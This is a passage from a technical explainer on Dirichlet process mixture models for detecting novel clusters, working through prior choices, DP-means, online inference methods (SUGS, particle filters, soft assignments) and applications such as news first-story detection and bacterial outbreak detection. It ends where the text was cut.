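Ferguson (1973), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems*, introduced the Dirichlet process for problems in which the unknown is a whole probability distribution. He wanted a prior that covers a wide range of distributions and keeps calculations manageable, and noted that it is easy to achieve either at the expense of the other.

A Dirichlet process produces a random distribution *G* and has two parameters, α and a base distribution *G*₀, which is the average of the distributions it can produce. If we divide the possible values into regions, the probabilities of the regions under *G* follow a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution for shares that add up to one. The parameters of this Dirichlet distribution are α times the probability of each region under *G*₀. A larger α keeps *G* closer to *G*₀. For a region with probability 0.5 under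 *G*₀, the probability under *G* has a standard deviation of 0.35 if α = 1, and 0.05 if α = 100.

Ferguson's main theorem is that after we observe *n* values drawn from *G*, our updated beliefs about *G* are again a Dirichlet process. So the next value is a fresh draw from *G*₀ with probability α/(*n* + α), and otherwise a copy of an earlier value picked at random. If *N* of the earlier values are the same, the next value copies them with probability *N*/(*n* + α), as in the restaurant.

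Blackwell and MacQueen (1973), in *Ferguson Distributions Via Polya Urn Schemes*, start from the same rule and derive Ferguson's process from it. They repeatedly draw a ball from an urn of coloured balls and return it with another of the same colour. They prove that the proportions of the colours converge to a random distribution, that this distribution is a draw from Ferguson's process, and that the draws from the urn are independent given the distribution. Draws that seem to depend on the history are therefore equivalent to independent samples from one unknown distribution.

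Ferguson saw a disadvantage in this copying, because a sample from *G* will eventually contain exact repeats, and measurements on a continuous scale shouldn't. In his example, he tests whether data are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with a Dirichlet process with a uniform base distribution as the alternative. The best test then rejects uniformity only when two observations are exactly equal.

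The repeats are useful for clustering because items that share a parameter make up a cluster. Antoniak (1974), in *Mixtures of Dirichlet Processes with Applications to Bayesian Nonparametric Problems*, worked out the case where the values drawn from *G* are hidden parameters that we see only through random error. This model is called a Dirichlet process mixture. In the small example, an item's parameter is the mean of its cluster, so two items can share a mean of exactly 10 and still measure 9.2 and 10.7.

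There is also a route that starts from an ordinary mixture. Neal (2000), in *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models*, takes one with *K* clusters whose weights have a Dirichlet prior with every parameter equal to α/*K*. After *n* items, the probability that the next one belongs to a particular cluster with *N* members is

(*N* + α/*K*) / (*n* + α)

Suppose α = 1 and *K* = 10, and only A and B have members. Each of the eight empty clusters has a probability of 0.1/101, for a total of 0.8/101. With *K* = 1,000, the 998 empty clusters have a total probability of 0.998/101. As *K* grows without limit, each empty cluster's probability falls to zero, but their total approaches 1/101, the probability of a new table in the restaurant.

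### Adding the measurement

The restaurant supplies prior probabilities, and the measurement *x* updates them by Bayes' rule:

1. Give each known cluster a weight equal to its size, and give a new cluster the weight α. (The divisor *n* + α is the same for all of them, so it cancels.)
2. Multiply the weight of each known cluster by its predictive density at *x*. This is the density that the model gives to a new member of the cluster, averaged over whatever remains unknown about the cluster's parameters.
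3. Multiply α by the predictive density of a new cluster at *x*. Nothing is known about the parameters of such a cluster, so this averages over the whole base distribution.
4. Divide each product by the sum of all of them.

The probability of a new cluster is then

*P*(new | *x*) = α *p*₀(*x*) / ( α *p*₀(*x*) + Σₖ *N*ₖ *p*ₖ(*x*) )

where *p*₀ is the predictive density of a new cluster, and *N*ₖ and *p*ₖ are the size and predictive density of known cluster *k*.

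For the small example, suppose we know that A and B have means of 0 and 10 and that every cluster has a standard deviation of 1. Let the base distribution for the means of new clusters be normal, with mean 4 and variance 24, which matches the scatter of A and B around the overall mean. Items also vary around their own cluster's mean with variance 1, so the total variance is 25 and *p*₀ is a normal density with mean 4 and standard deviation 5. The table shows the calculation with α = 1.

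| Item | 60 × density of A | 40 × density of B | 1 × density of a new cluster | Probability of a new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00009 | 0.00006 | 0.078 | 0.998 |
| 3.5 | 0.052 | Below 0.0000001 | 0.079 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.266 | Below 0.0000001 | 0.078 | 0.23 |

Under the model, the item at 5 almost certainly belongs to a new cluster, even though the prior probability of a new cluster was only 1%. The density under a new cluster is nearly the same for all three items, so their probabilities differ mainly because A fits some of them better than others.

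If we flag every item for which a new cluster is the most probable option, we flag anything between 3.4 and 6.7, below −3.7 or above 13.8. That works like a distance threshold of 3.3 to 3.8 standard deviations, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%. The threshold is lower in the gap between the clusters because the base distribution puts new clusters there more often than at the extremes.

Software differs in how it uses the probabilities. The prediction function of the R package *dirichletprocess* (2026) draws a cluster label at random according to them, so it would put the item at 3.5 in a new cluster on about 60% of runs. Gu, Teng and He (2026), in *DP-BOA*, pick the most probable option instead. They use this rule to sort images into known and new categories as the images arrive. They contrast it with methods that create a category only when an item matches no existing one closely enough.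 The Dirichlet process mixture instead compares the evidence for a new category with the evidence for each existing one.

Once an item has started a cluster, later items can join it. Suppose the item at 5 has become the first member of cluster C. The centre of C is still uncertain after one item, so C's predictive density is wide, with mean 4.96 and standard deviation 1.4. An item at 5.5 then has a 77% probability of belonging to C and a 22% probability of starting another cluster. Once C has ten members that average 5, its predictive standard deviation is 1.05, and the probability that an item at 5.5 starts another cluster is about 2%.

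All these figures take the earlier assignments as known. Normally they aren't, and there are 115,975 ways to group just ten items. Neal says that exact calculation is infeasible for more than a few observations. The usual approach is Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly removes one item, applies the rule above as if that item were the last to arrive, and reassigns it at random. Exchangeability is what makes this legitimate. (Gibbs sampling needs the whole dataset at hand, and *Scalable Model-Based Clustering with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) is among the works that adapt the model to items that keep arriving.)

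### What moves the threshold

Taking logarithms shows what kind of distance threshold the rule amounts to. Let *D* be the item's distance from the centroid of a known cluster in standard deviations, *s* the standard deviation of that cluster, and *m*₀ and *s*₀ the mean and standard deviation of *p*₀. With one feature, a new cluster is more probable than the known one if

*D*² > 2 ln(*N*/α) + 2 ln(*s*₀/*s*) + (*x* − *m*₀)²/*s*₀²

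For cluster A the first two terms are 8.2 and 3.2, and the third is close to zero in the gap. The threshold for *D* is therefore √11.4, or 3.4. The table shows how changing one setting at a time affects the item at 3.5.

| Change | Probability of a new cluster at 3.5 | Distance from A, towards B, at which a new cluster becomes more probable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 3.4 |
| A has 6,000 items instead of 60 | 0.015 | 4.5 |
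| *s*₀ is 50 instead of 5 | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| α is 0.1 instead of 1 | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| α is 10 instead of 1 | 0.94 | 2.6 |

The effect of cluster size is reasonable. Among 6,000 members of A, we'd expect about 1.4 to measure above 3.5 by chance, while among 60 members we'd expect 0.014. A fixed threshold doesn't account for this difference. Under the Bayesian rule, the larger the cluster, the more evidence it takes to assign an item at its edge to a new cluster. The drawback is that a rare new class close to a very large cluster becomes harder to detect.

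A very wide base distribution makes the model less likely to assign an item to a new cluster. This effect is less intuitive, because someone who knows little about where new clusters might appear could choose a wide distribution expecting the opposite. The reason is that a density has to integrate to one, so spreading it over a range ten times as wide makes it about ten times lower near the data. If a new cluster could be almost anywhere between −100 and 100, one is unlikely to appear at 3.5, right beside A.

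The rule depends on α and *p*₀ only through their product, so a tenfold cut in α gives the same two figures as a tenfold increase in *s*₀. With many features, the base distribution largely determines what counts as a new cluster, because the term 2 ln(*s*₀/*s*) appears once for every feature. If *s*₀ is five times *s* in each of 768 features, these terms add up to about 2,470, while changing α by a factor of ten moves the threshold for *D*² by only 4.6.

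### Choosing α and the base distribution

Rao warns that inferences are most sensitive to the prior when the data are ambiguous, which is also when people most want the model's help. A common response is to give α a prior of its own. Antoniak showed that if the clusters are known and *G*₀ is continuous and doesn't vary with α, the number of clusters contains all the information about α, and their sizes add nothing. If 100 items form two clusters, the best-fitting α is about 0.2. With that value, the probability that the item at 3.5 starts a new cluster falls from 0.60 to 0.23.

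Gu and colleagues set the base distribution by using the known classes as a guide to what new ones will look like. They centre it on the overall mean of the labelled training data. They set the expected spread inside a new cluster to the average spread inside the known classes, and use the scatter of the known class means to estimate how far apart cluster centres lie. In the small example, this gives a new-cluster density with mean 4 and a standard deviation of about 7.3, which is a very rough estimate because there are only two known classes.

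In Gu and colleagues' model, the mean and spread of each cluster are both unknown, and the base distribution covers both. The predictive densities are then Student's *t* distributions, which have heavier tails than normal distributions and approach them as a cluster gains members. The setting *n*₀ controls how strongly the prior favors new classes with the same shape as the known ones. Gu and colleagues found that no single value of *n*₀ worked across datasets, so they set it to half the average size of the known classes, up to a cap. Without the cap, the prior could become strong enough to suppress new classes with a different shape.

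They report that the value of α, by contrast, made little difference, and they use the same value for every dataset. That fits the arithmetic above for data with many features, but it doesn't mean the prior as a whole is unimportant.

The method also assumes that new classes will be scattered in the same way as the old ones. If the training classes are ten breeds of dog, the base distribution will be narrow and suited to an eleventh breed. The model might still classify a truck as new, but only because the known breeds fit it even worse than the prior does.

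### A relative score

The truck shows that the probability of a new cluster is only a relative score. A high value means that the prior explains the item better than the known clusters do, but the prior may still explain it very badly. The overall density in the table is the sum of the products from the rule, divided by *n* + α, so it measures how well the whole model accounts for the item.

| Item | Probability of a new cluster | Density of a new cluster there | Overall density |
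|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.058 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.078 | 0.0008 |
| 30 | Above 0.999999 | 0.0000001 | 0.000000001 |

The misreading at 30 gets an even higher probability of belonging to a new cluster than the item at 5, although under the base distribution only about one in five million members of a new cluster would lie that far from 4. The model must assign every item to either a known cluster or a new one, so an item that fits the known clusters poorly enough is assigned to a new one even if it fits that poorly too. The overall density is hundreds of thousands of times lower at 30 than at 5, so it can be used to tell the two cases apart.

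The model can also make the opposite error. With a base distribution so wide that *s*₀ is 50, an item at 3.9 has a probability of only 0.40 of belonging to a new cluster, so the model assigns it to A. Fewer than one in 10,000 members of A lie that far from its centre, but a new cluster would explain the item even less well.

A relative score has the advantage that any effect that makes an item equally unusual under every candidate cancels out. The relative Mahalanobis distance for neural network features is based on the same idea. The probability is therefore best read only as a comparison between putting the item in an existing group and putting it in a group of its own.

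*Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for Open-World Intent Discovery Under an evolving Label Space* (2026) describes a system that uses an absolute score instead. It fits a Dirichlet process mixture only to trusted examples of the known classes, which it calls intents, and scores items by their log-likelihood under the fitted model. The system assigns an item to a known class only if there is enough evidence, and passes the rest on as novelty candidates. A cluster of candidates becomes a new class only if it has enough members, has a high enough internal likelihood and is reliable enough. A single misreading at 30 would have too few members to become a class, even if its relative score strongly favored a new cluster.

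### How many clusters to expect

The prior also implies how fast the number of clusters grows. The *i*-th item starts a new cluster with probability α/(α + *i* − 1), whatever happened before it. The expected number of clusters among *n* items is therefore

α/α + α/(α + 1) + α/(α + 2) + … + α/(α + *n* − 1)

With α = 1, this sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, or 5.2 for 100 items and 9.8 for 10,000. It grows logarithmically with *n*. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (2011) gives the approximation α log *n*, and Antoniak gives α log((*n* + α)/α), which is more accurate when α is large. For α = 10 and 10,000 items, the exact sum is 69.6, Antoniak's formula gives 69.1, and α log *n* gives 92.1.

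Exactly two clusters among 100 items, as in the small example, would be a little unusual under α = 1, with a prior probability of 5.2%.

The sizes of the clusters also depend on α. As Rao explains, as the data grow, the number of clusters with exactly one member approaches a Poisson distribution with mean α, and the number with exactly two members approaches one with mean α/2. With α = 1, we should expect about one singleton, whether there are 1,000 items or a million. Suppose that one reading in 1,000 is a misreading and that the misreadings land in unrelated places. Among 10,000 readings there would be about ten singletons, far more than the one expected under the prior. Raising α to 10 would accommodate them, but it would also raise the expected total to about 70 clusters, most of them with several members.

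Logarithmic growth is slow but never stops, so the model may keep adding small extra clusters as more data arrives, even if all of it comes from A and B.

The Pitman–Yor process generalises the Dirichlet process with an additional parameter, the discount β (0 ≤ β < 1), which lets the number of clusters grow faster. If *n* items have formed *K* clusters so far, the next item joins a known cluster of size *N* with probability (*N* − β)/(*n* + α) and starts a new one with probability (α + β*K*)/(*n* + α). The discount subtracts β from the weight of each known cluster and adds the total, β*K*, to the weight of a new one. When β is 0, the model is the Dirichlet process.

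With a positive discount, the number of clusters grows roughly in proportion to *n* to the power β. The table compares the expected numbers for α = 1.

| Items | Dirichlet process | Pitman–Yor process with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 224 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 2,255 |

This suits data with a few large groups and a long tail of small ones. Word frequencies are the standard example, because new words keep appearing however long a text gets.

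The choice between the Dirichlet and Pitman–Yor processes matters most late in a stream. After 10,000 items, the prior probability of a new cluster is 0.01% under the Dirichlet process with α = 1, and 1.1% under the Pitman–Yor process in the table, which would typically have 224 clusters by then. Where new kinds of item keep turning up, as new species might in a biological survey, the Dirichlet process would eventually give new clusters too low a probability. In the small example, which has two clusters, the same discount modestly raises the probability that the item at 3.5 belongs to a new cluster, from 0.60 to 0.75.

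### DP-means: from probabilities back to a distance threshold

The Dirichlet process mixture is closely related to the simplest detector, a distance threshold. In *Revisiting k-means*, Kulis and Jordan (2011) start by noting that k-means is a limiting case of a Gaussian mixture. If every cluster has the same variance in all directions and that variance shrinks towards zero, each item's share in its nearest cluster approaches 100%, and the fitting procedure becomes k-means. They apply the same limit to the Dirichlet process mixture.

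Let *v* be the variance inside every cluster and ρ the variance of the cluster centres under the base distribution. If an item with *d* features is at a Euclidean distance *r* from the centroid of a cluster with *N* members, and at a distance *r*₀ from the mean of the base distribution, the competing products are

- known cluster: *N* (2π*v*)^(−*d*/2) exp( −*r*²/(2*v*) )
- new cluster: α (2π(ρ + *v*))^(−*d*/2) exp( −*r*₀²/(2(ρ + *v*)) )

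If *v* shrinks while α stays fixed, the product for the known cluster collapses for any item not exactly at its centroid, and every item ends up in a cluster of its own. To prevent this, Kulis and Jordan make α shrink too, at a matching rate:

α = (1 + ρ/*v*)^(*d*/2) exp( −λ/(2*v*) )

Here λ is a positive number that the user chooses. After we substitute this and cancel the common factor, the products become

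- known cluster: *N* exp( −*r*²/(2*v*) )
- new cluster: exp( −λ/(2*v*) − *r*₀²/(2(ρ + *v*)) )

As *v* approaches zero, the terms divided by *v* outweigh all the others. The item then joins the nearest cluster if its squared distance *r*² is at most λ, and otherwise starts a new one.

For example, the item at 3.5 has a squared distance of 12.25 from A. Suppose λ = 9, a threshold distance of 3. With a within-cluster variance of 1, the probability that the item starts a new cluster is 0.08. This probability rises to 0.30 at a variance of 0.5, 0.92 at 0.25, and more than 0.9999 at 0.1.

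The resulting algorithm, DP-means, works like k-means with one extra check. It begins with a single cluster centred on the mean of all the data. Whenever an item's squared distance from every centroid exceeds λ, the algorithm starts a new cluster at that item.

This is essentially the test in MacQueen's 1967 program, with λ equal to the square of his distance *R*. The derivation gives a Bayesian reason for the test, but it loses some of the original model in the limit. Cluster size no longer has any effect, so the item at 3.5 starts a new cluster whether A has 60 members or 6,000. The base distribution and the probabilities disappear as well. Kulis and Jordan wanted the resulting method because it is fast and easy to run on large datasets.

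They also prove that each pass of DP-means reduces, or at least never increases, the quantity

(sum of squared distances from items to their centroids) + λ × (number of clusters)

So λ is both a penalty for each cluster and a distance threshold, and the two roles can conflict. If the item at 5 is added to the small example, giving it its own cluster lowers the sum of squares by about 24, but splitting A in half lowers it by about 38 because A has so many members. The best clustering by this measure therefore never consists of A, B and the item at 5 as three separate clusters, whatever the value of λ.

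DP-means can still find that grouping, because it stops as soon as a pass over the items fails to improve the arrangement. If it starts from the centroids of A and B with λ = 16, it keeps both clusters intact and puts the item at 5 in a new one. But Kulis and Jordan note that the result depends on the order in which the algorithm processes the items. A more reliable way to detect novelty is to fit the clusters to ordinary data first and then use λ only as a distance threshold, chosen for its false-alarm rate.

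## How are new clusters added while data keep arriving?

Exact inference in a Dirichlet process mixture has to weigh every possible grouping of the items so far, and the number of groupings rises from 115,975 for 10 items to about 52 trillion for 20. In *A Probabilistic Model for Online Document Clustering with Application to Novelty Detection*, Zhang, Ghahramani and Yang call the exact update correct but intractable. With *m* clusters, each new item would split the model into *m* + 1 copies, one for each existing cluster and one for a new cluster.

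Gibbs sampling avoids this but needs the whole dataset. Online methods process each item once and keep only a summary of each cluster. For a Gaussian cluster, the summary is the number of members, their mean and their covariance. With 50 features, that is 1,326 numbers per cluster, however long the stream runs.

### Committing to each item at once

The simplest online method is sequential updating and greedy search (SUGS), which Wang and Dunson published in 2011. For each item, it computes the probability that the item belongs to each known cluster or to a new one, then assigns it to the most probable. It updates that cluster's summary and never changes the assignment afterward.

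The result can depend on the order in which items arrive. Suppose clusters A and B from the small example are known, α is 1 and the base distribution is unchanged. Three new items measure 3.5, 5 and 6.5. In both orders below, the item at 3.5 starts a new cluster, with a probability of 60%.

| Order | Second item | Third item | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5, 5, 6.5 | 5 joins 3.5 (68%) | 6.5 joins them (53%) | One new cluster |
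| 3.5, 6.5, 5 | 6.5 starts its own cluster (52%) | 5 joins 6.5 (42%, against 39% for joining 3.5) | Two new clusters |

In the first order, the item at 5 links the other two into one cluster, but in the second it arrives after they have been separated. Exact inference gives the same probabilities in any order. It assigns 27% to a single new cluster containing all three items and 17% to the greedy result from the second order. Both groupings are uncertain, but SUGS keeps only one and does not record the uncertainty.

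The choice of α also matters more when decisions are final. SUGS can handle uncertainty about α by tracking a grid of possible values, which adds to the cost. Tsiligkaridis and Forsythe (2014), in *Adaptive Low-Complexity Sequential Inference for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models*, replace the grid with a formula. They start with an exponential prior on α with rate λ, and show that after *i* items have formed *k* clusters, the average value of α is approximately

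α = *k* / (λ + ln *i*)

In the small example, which has 100 items and two clusters, setting λ = 1 gives α = 0.36. This lowers the probability that an item at 3.5 starts a new cluster from 0.60 to 0.35, so A becomes the most probable choice. If another item starts a third cluster, α rises to 0.53.

A false cluster therefore makes further false clusters more likely. Tsiligkaridis and Forsythe prove that the number of clusters still grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of items if the model comes to fit the data closely and the density of a new cluster is never more than a fixed multiple of the density of the known ones. Gross errors can make that multiple enormous. In the small example, the density of a new cluster at 30 is more than 10⁸⁰ times that of A and B combined, which is too large a multiple for the guarantee to be useful.

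The method can undo some bad decisions by removing clusters with very little weight and merging clusters that have had similar probabilities for most items. In a test on 1,000 MNIST images, each reduced to 50 features, it found all ten digits with 23 clusters. A competing online method with the same removal and merging steps used 56 clusters and found only some of the digits.

Merging clusters could reunite 3.5 with 5 and 6.5, but no later step can split a cluster that wrongly combines two classes, because the items have been discarded. Removing small clusters can delete a new class before it grows. For example, a minimum weight of 1% would remove a cluster whose only member was the 101st item.

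### Keeping several groupings alive

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a limited number of groupings, called particles, instead of one. Dundar, Akova and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Nonexhaustive Learning for Online Discovery and Modeling of Emerging Classes*, use a version with four steps for each new item:

1. Extend each particle in every possible way, by putting the item in each of its clusters and in a new one.
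2. Multiply the particle's weight by the prior probability of that choice and by the predictive density of the item.
3. Select a fixed number of the extended particles at random, favouring those with high weights.
4. Discard the rest.

A particle filter with a single particle would be the greedy method if it always selected the best option. With more particles, it can recover from an unlucky order of arrival. After the items at 3.5 and 6.5 have arrived, the most probable grouping puts them in separate new clusters (34%), and the grouping in which they share a new cluster ranks fourth (14%). A simplified filter that kept the best four groupings would retain the shared cluster, and once the item at 5 arrived, a single cluster of all three would become the most probable grouping. A filter that kept only the best three would have permanently discarded the shared cluster before the item at 5 arrived.

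Memory and computation grow with the number of particles. Dundar and colleagues used 2,000 particles on data with 28 classes and 50 features. With these settings, each new item requires about 58,000 density calculations. If every particle stores its own cluster summaries, the summaries take up about 74 million numbers in total.

### Sharing an item between clusters

Streaming variational methods keep a single set of clusters but let an item belong partly to several. The item at 3.5 would count as 0.6 of a member of a new cluster and 0.4 of a member of A. A's size would rise from 60 to 60.4, and its mean from 0 to about 0.02. "Variational" means that the method approximates the exact distribution over groupings as closely as it can with a simpler one, in which each item has its own separate cluster probabilities.

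Schaeffer, Bordelon and colleagues, in *Efficient Online Inference for Nonparametric Mixture Models*, apply soft assignments to the Chinese restaurant process. The ordinary rule requires definite table sizes. Their recursive version replaces the size of cluster *k* with *S*ₖ, the sum of the shares that earlier items had in it. Before the measurement of item *t* is taken into account, the probability that it belongs to cluster *k* is approximately

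( *S*ₖ + α × *P*(*k* − 1 clusters so far) ) / (*t* − 1 + α)

The second term is the probability that *k* is the next unused table. The formula is exact when there are no measurements but approximate otherwise, because the method never revises an item's shares after later items arrive. If many items near 4 arrived later, the item at 3.5 would still count as 0.4 of a member of A. Such an error matters less as *S*ₖ grows.

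If the number of clusters grows logarithmically with the number of items *t*, as it does under the prior, memory also grows logarithmically and total time is proportional to *t* log *t*. In the worst case, the number of clusters grows in proportion to *t*, so memory is proportional to *t* and total time to *t*².

Soft assignment gives every item at least a tiny probability of belonging to a new cluster, so the method needs a rule for when to create one. Zhang and colleagues create a cluster only when that is the most probable option. Lin's 2013 variational method uses a fixed threshold on the probability of a new cluster, and Tsiligkaridis and Forsythe found that its results depended heavily on the threshold.

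The table compares the approaches for a model with *K* clusters.

| Method | Memory | Work for each new item | Can it undo an early mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs sampling | Every item | Repeated passes over all the items | Yes |
| Greedy (SUGS) | One summary per cluster | *K* + 1 comparisons, one update | No |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, *M* particles | Up to *M* summaries per cluster | About *M* × (*K* + 1) comparisons | Only while a particle with the right grouping survives |
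| Soft assignments | One summary per cluster | *K* + 1 comparisons, up to *K* + 1 updates | No, but its effect shrinks |

Results are mixed on whether soft assignments beat greedy ones. Tsiligkaridis and Forsythe's greedy method did better than Lin's soft one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that SUGS did so badly on synthetic data that they added a note saying their code was correct and Lin had seen the same behaviour. They also clustered Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The recursive method matched the true characters better than the other online methods at every value of α except the lowest, 0.01, where SUGS did better. They admit that the recursive method's clusters weren't excellent.

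### First stories in the news

Zhang and colleagues applied a Dirichlet process mixture to first-story detection, the task of finding the earliest report of each new event in a news stream. Each cluster represents an event and has its own word frequencies. The base distribution represents general English, with word frequencies from about a million documents. A story's novelty score is the log probability that it starts a new cluster.

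They estimated the settings on one news collection, TDT2, and tested the method on another, TDT3. TDT2 contained 62,962 stories, of which 8,401 were labeled as belonging to 96 events. In one version of the model α was constant, and in another it varied with position in the stream.

The standard cost for this task is the share of first stories missed plus 4.9 times the false-alarm rate, so a system that never raises an alarm has a cost of 1. Results in the table weight every event equally, except in the last column, which weights every story equally. GAC-INCR, the leading system in the official 2002 and 2003 evaluations, flags a story if its cluster is too dissimilar from every earlier cluster.

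| Method | First stories missed | False-alarm rate | Cost | Cost, weighted by story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAC-INCR | 56% | 2.7% | 0.695 | 0.709 |
| Logistic regression | 57% | 2.6% | 0.703 | 0.691 |
| Dirichlet process, fixed α | 47% | 4.7% | 0.705 | 0.774 |
| Dirichlet process, varying α | 58% | 2.3% | 0.690 | 0.754 |
| The same with soft updates | 88% | 0.5% | 0.903 | 0.903 |

The Dirichlet process with varying α has the lowest cost by event, but its lead over GAC-INCR is negligible. Nearly all the miss rates are multiples of 1/57, which suggests that the test had about 57 events. Missing one more event would add 1.8 points to the miss rate, four times the gap between the two methods. Weighted by story, both versions of the Dirichlet process did worse than GAC-INCR. All the costs are optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues report the lowest cost that any threshold achieves on the test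 data.

Soft updates didn't help either. They gave exactly the same results as hard updates when α was fixed, and far worse results when α varied.

### Emerging bacteria

Dundar and colleagues wanted to recognise an outbreak caused by a type of bacterium missing from the training library. They argue that Zhang and colleagues' method is suboptimal because it never updates an item's probabilities after first evaluating them, and they use particles to address this.

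Their data came from 2,054 colonies of 28 types of bacteria common in food. A laser shone through each colony produced a scatter pattern, which they described with 50 features. They trained on 70% of the samples from 24 types and tested on the remaining samples, including all those from the other four types. They set α to 10, which corresponded to a 95% prior probability that a sample belonged to a known type.

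The table shows the share of each group's samples that the method classified correctly, and in brackets the average number of clusters it created for each new type. The earlier method comes from the same research group and uses the same Gaussian model without a Dirichlet process prior. The last column is for a classifier trained on all 28 types.

| Samples | Particles | Earlier method | Trained on all types |
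|---|---|---|---|
| 24 known types | 91.1% | 91.2% | 94.0% |
| New type 1 | 75.7% (2.0) | 60.5% (2.7) | 88.5% |
| New type 2 | 90.7% (1.3) | 82.8% (5.5) | 94.1% |
| New type 3 | 99.5% (1.7) | 87.6% (1.7) | 100% |
| New type 4 | 99.5% (1.2) | 92.5% (4.0) | 100% |

For the two new types that were easiest to separate, the method did almost as well as if it had trained on them. Fewer clusters are useful because a laboratory has to analyse each unknown cluster to find out whether it is dangerous. Even with 2,000 particles, accuracy still depended on the order of the samples. When Dundar and colleagues repeated the test with different orders, the accuracy for new type 2 had a standard deviation of 8 points.

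New types made up roughly a third of the test samples, far more than in routine monitoring, so the method had plenty of examples from which to form each cluster. All the results come from a single choice of which four types to leave out.

### Why exchangeability suits changing data badly

In an outbreak, many samples of a new type arrive close together. Because the ordinary Chinese restaurant process is exchangeable, it treats this burst the same as an equal number of samples spread over several years. It also gives full weight to clusters that have stopped producing samples, and its probability of a new cluster falls towards zero as the stream gets longer. Dundar and colleagues identify the treatment of bursts and the falling probability as weaknesses of their model.

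In *On Generative Models for Sequential Formation of Clusters*, Djurić and Yu keep the probability of a new table from falling towards zero by making customers leave the restaurant. Each customer stays until *N* others have arrived, so only the last *N* − 1 customers affect where the next one sits. Once the restaurant is full, the probability of a new table stays at α/(*N* − 1 + α). With α = 1 and *N* = 100, it is 1% after 10,000 customers, compared with 0.01% in the ordinary Chinese restaurant process. The expected number of occupied tables settles at 5.2 instead of growing without limit.

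This also stops new clusters from becoming less likely as existing ones grow. If about 60 of the last 100 items belong to A, an item at 3.5 has a probability of about 0.60 of starting a new cluster, instead of 0.015, even after A has gained 6,000 members. However, false alarms don't become rarer either. About five in every 10,000 ordinary items would keep starting their own clusters.

Djurić and Yu also let α change over time, so that new clusters can be common in one period and rare in another. They use simulations to check their formulas for the average number of tables, but don't apply the model to real data.

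A gentler alternative is to reduce the weight of items as they age. In the time-sensitive Chinese restaurant process, which Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty introduced in 2005, an item's weight falls exponentially with age. Suppose weights fall by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 100 items, and cluster B, with a weight of 40, stops producing items. After another 200 items its weight is 5.4, and after 1,000 it is 0.002. An item at 10, the centre of B, then has a 98% probability of starting a new cluster. This is useful if B was a fault that someone has repaired, because its return should raise an alarm. It is a drawback if B is a machine that runs only at weekends, because the model will report its normal output as new every Saturday.

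The distance-dependent Chinese restaurant process, which Blei and Frazier introduced in 2011, is more flexible. It links items to each other with probabilities that depend on how far apart they are in time or space. But it isn't practical for streams, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, and an item can be linked to one that hasn't arrived yet.

Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Streaming Inference for Infinite Non-Stationary Clustering*, propose a compromise, the Dynamical Chinese Restaurant Process. A linear equation describes how the size of each table changes between arrivals. Constant sizes give the ordinary process, and exponential decay gives the time-sensitive one. Sizes can also decay hyperbolically, which is fast at first and slow later, or oscillate, which would suit the weekend machine. The earlier recursive method uses the ordinary,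 exchangeable prior, but its calculation doesn't rely on exchangeability. Inference here extends that method by letting each *S*ₖ change with time.

Schaeffer and colleagues generated 3,600 synthetic datasets of 1,000 items each, with four kinds of dynamics. Their model was competitive with the alternatives when cluster sizes were constant and did better when they changed. This test strongly favours the model, because the data came from the same process that it assumes, while the alternatives assume that nothing changes. In a second test, a simulated agent moved through a building and grouped its observations into rooms. The model gave distinct rooms their own clusters and put identical-looking hallways in one cluster, but the paper shows only examples of this, without error rates.

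All these models let cluster sizes change, which suits a shift in class proportions, such as A falling from 60% of items to 30%. None includes a rule for how a cluster's centre moves, so if the instrument drifts and B's centre moves from 10 towards 5, they model the change no better than the ordinary process does.

### Neural networks that add clusters

With images, the measurements themselves usually come from a neural network, which may also have to change as new classes arrive. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Streaming Adaptive Nonparametric Variational Autoencoder*, train the network and the clusters together. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short vector and reconstructs the image from it. Their version, AdapVAE, fits a Dirichlet process mixture to the vectors. It handles each batch of data as follows:

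1. Generate some artificial images from the current model and add them to the batch.
2. Update the network, then compute a vector for each image.
3. Update the clusters, using the results of the previous batch as the prior.
4. Propose new clusters (a "birth" move), and merge similar ones if this improves the fit.

The artificial images stop the network from forgetting. When AdapVAE learned the digits 0 and 1 and then trained on 2 and 3 without these images, it turned the stored centres of the first two clusters into pictures of 2s and 3s. The model can also go over the current batch several times, which lets it correct mistakes there but not in earlier batches.

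Zhao and colleagues measured how common a new class has to be for AdapVAE to detect it. They trained the model on the MNIST digits 0 to 4, then supplied ten batches of 1,000 images that also contained some 5s. With an average of ten 5s per batch, the model didn't find the new digit. With 20, it put 76% of the 5s in a new cluster. With 200, it split the 5s into two clusters with different styles of handwriting.

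In another test, the digits arrived two at a time, in five batches of 10,000 images. The new clusters captured at least 95% of the images of every digit except 5, for which they captured 77%. The 1s ended up in three clusters. But every real image in each batch belonged to a new class, so the test gives little evidence of how often ordinary images would start false clusters. The network also started from weights pre-trained for an earlier clustering method, and that pre-training may have used images of all ten digits.

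CN-DPM, which Lee and colleagues published in 2020, adds a new component for data that the existing ones don't explain. They designed it for task-free continual learning, in which the network gets no signal when one task ends and another begins.

Two methods from 2026 also use Dirichlet process mixtures but handle the risk of committing too early differently. DP-BOA commits each image to a category immediately, much as SUGS does, while the system for discovering new intents waits for a group of candidates.

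## Does a Bayesian score beat a plain distance on neural network features?

Novelty detectors for images and text usually work on embeddings, the vectors a neural network uses to represent its inputs. The standard cluster-based score for embeddings is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. A Dirichlet process mixture usually ranks novel items better than this distance does, but so does a simple 2021 correction to the distance. The mixture's score and the corrected distance are nearly the same calculation. Compared with the corrected distance, more flexible Bayesian models score about one percentage point of AUROC higher on some datasets and up to nine points lower on others.

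### The Mahalanobis score

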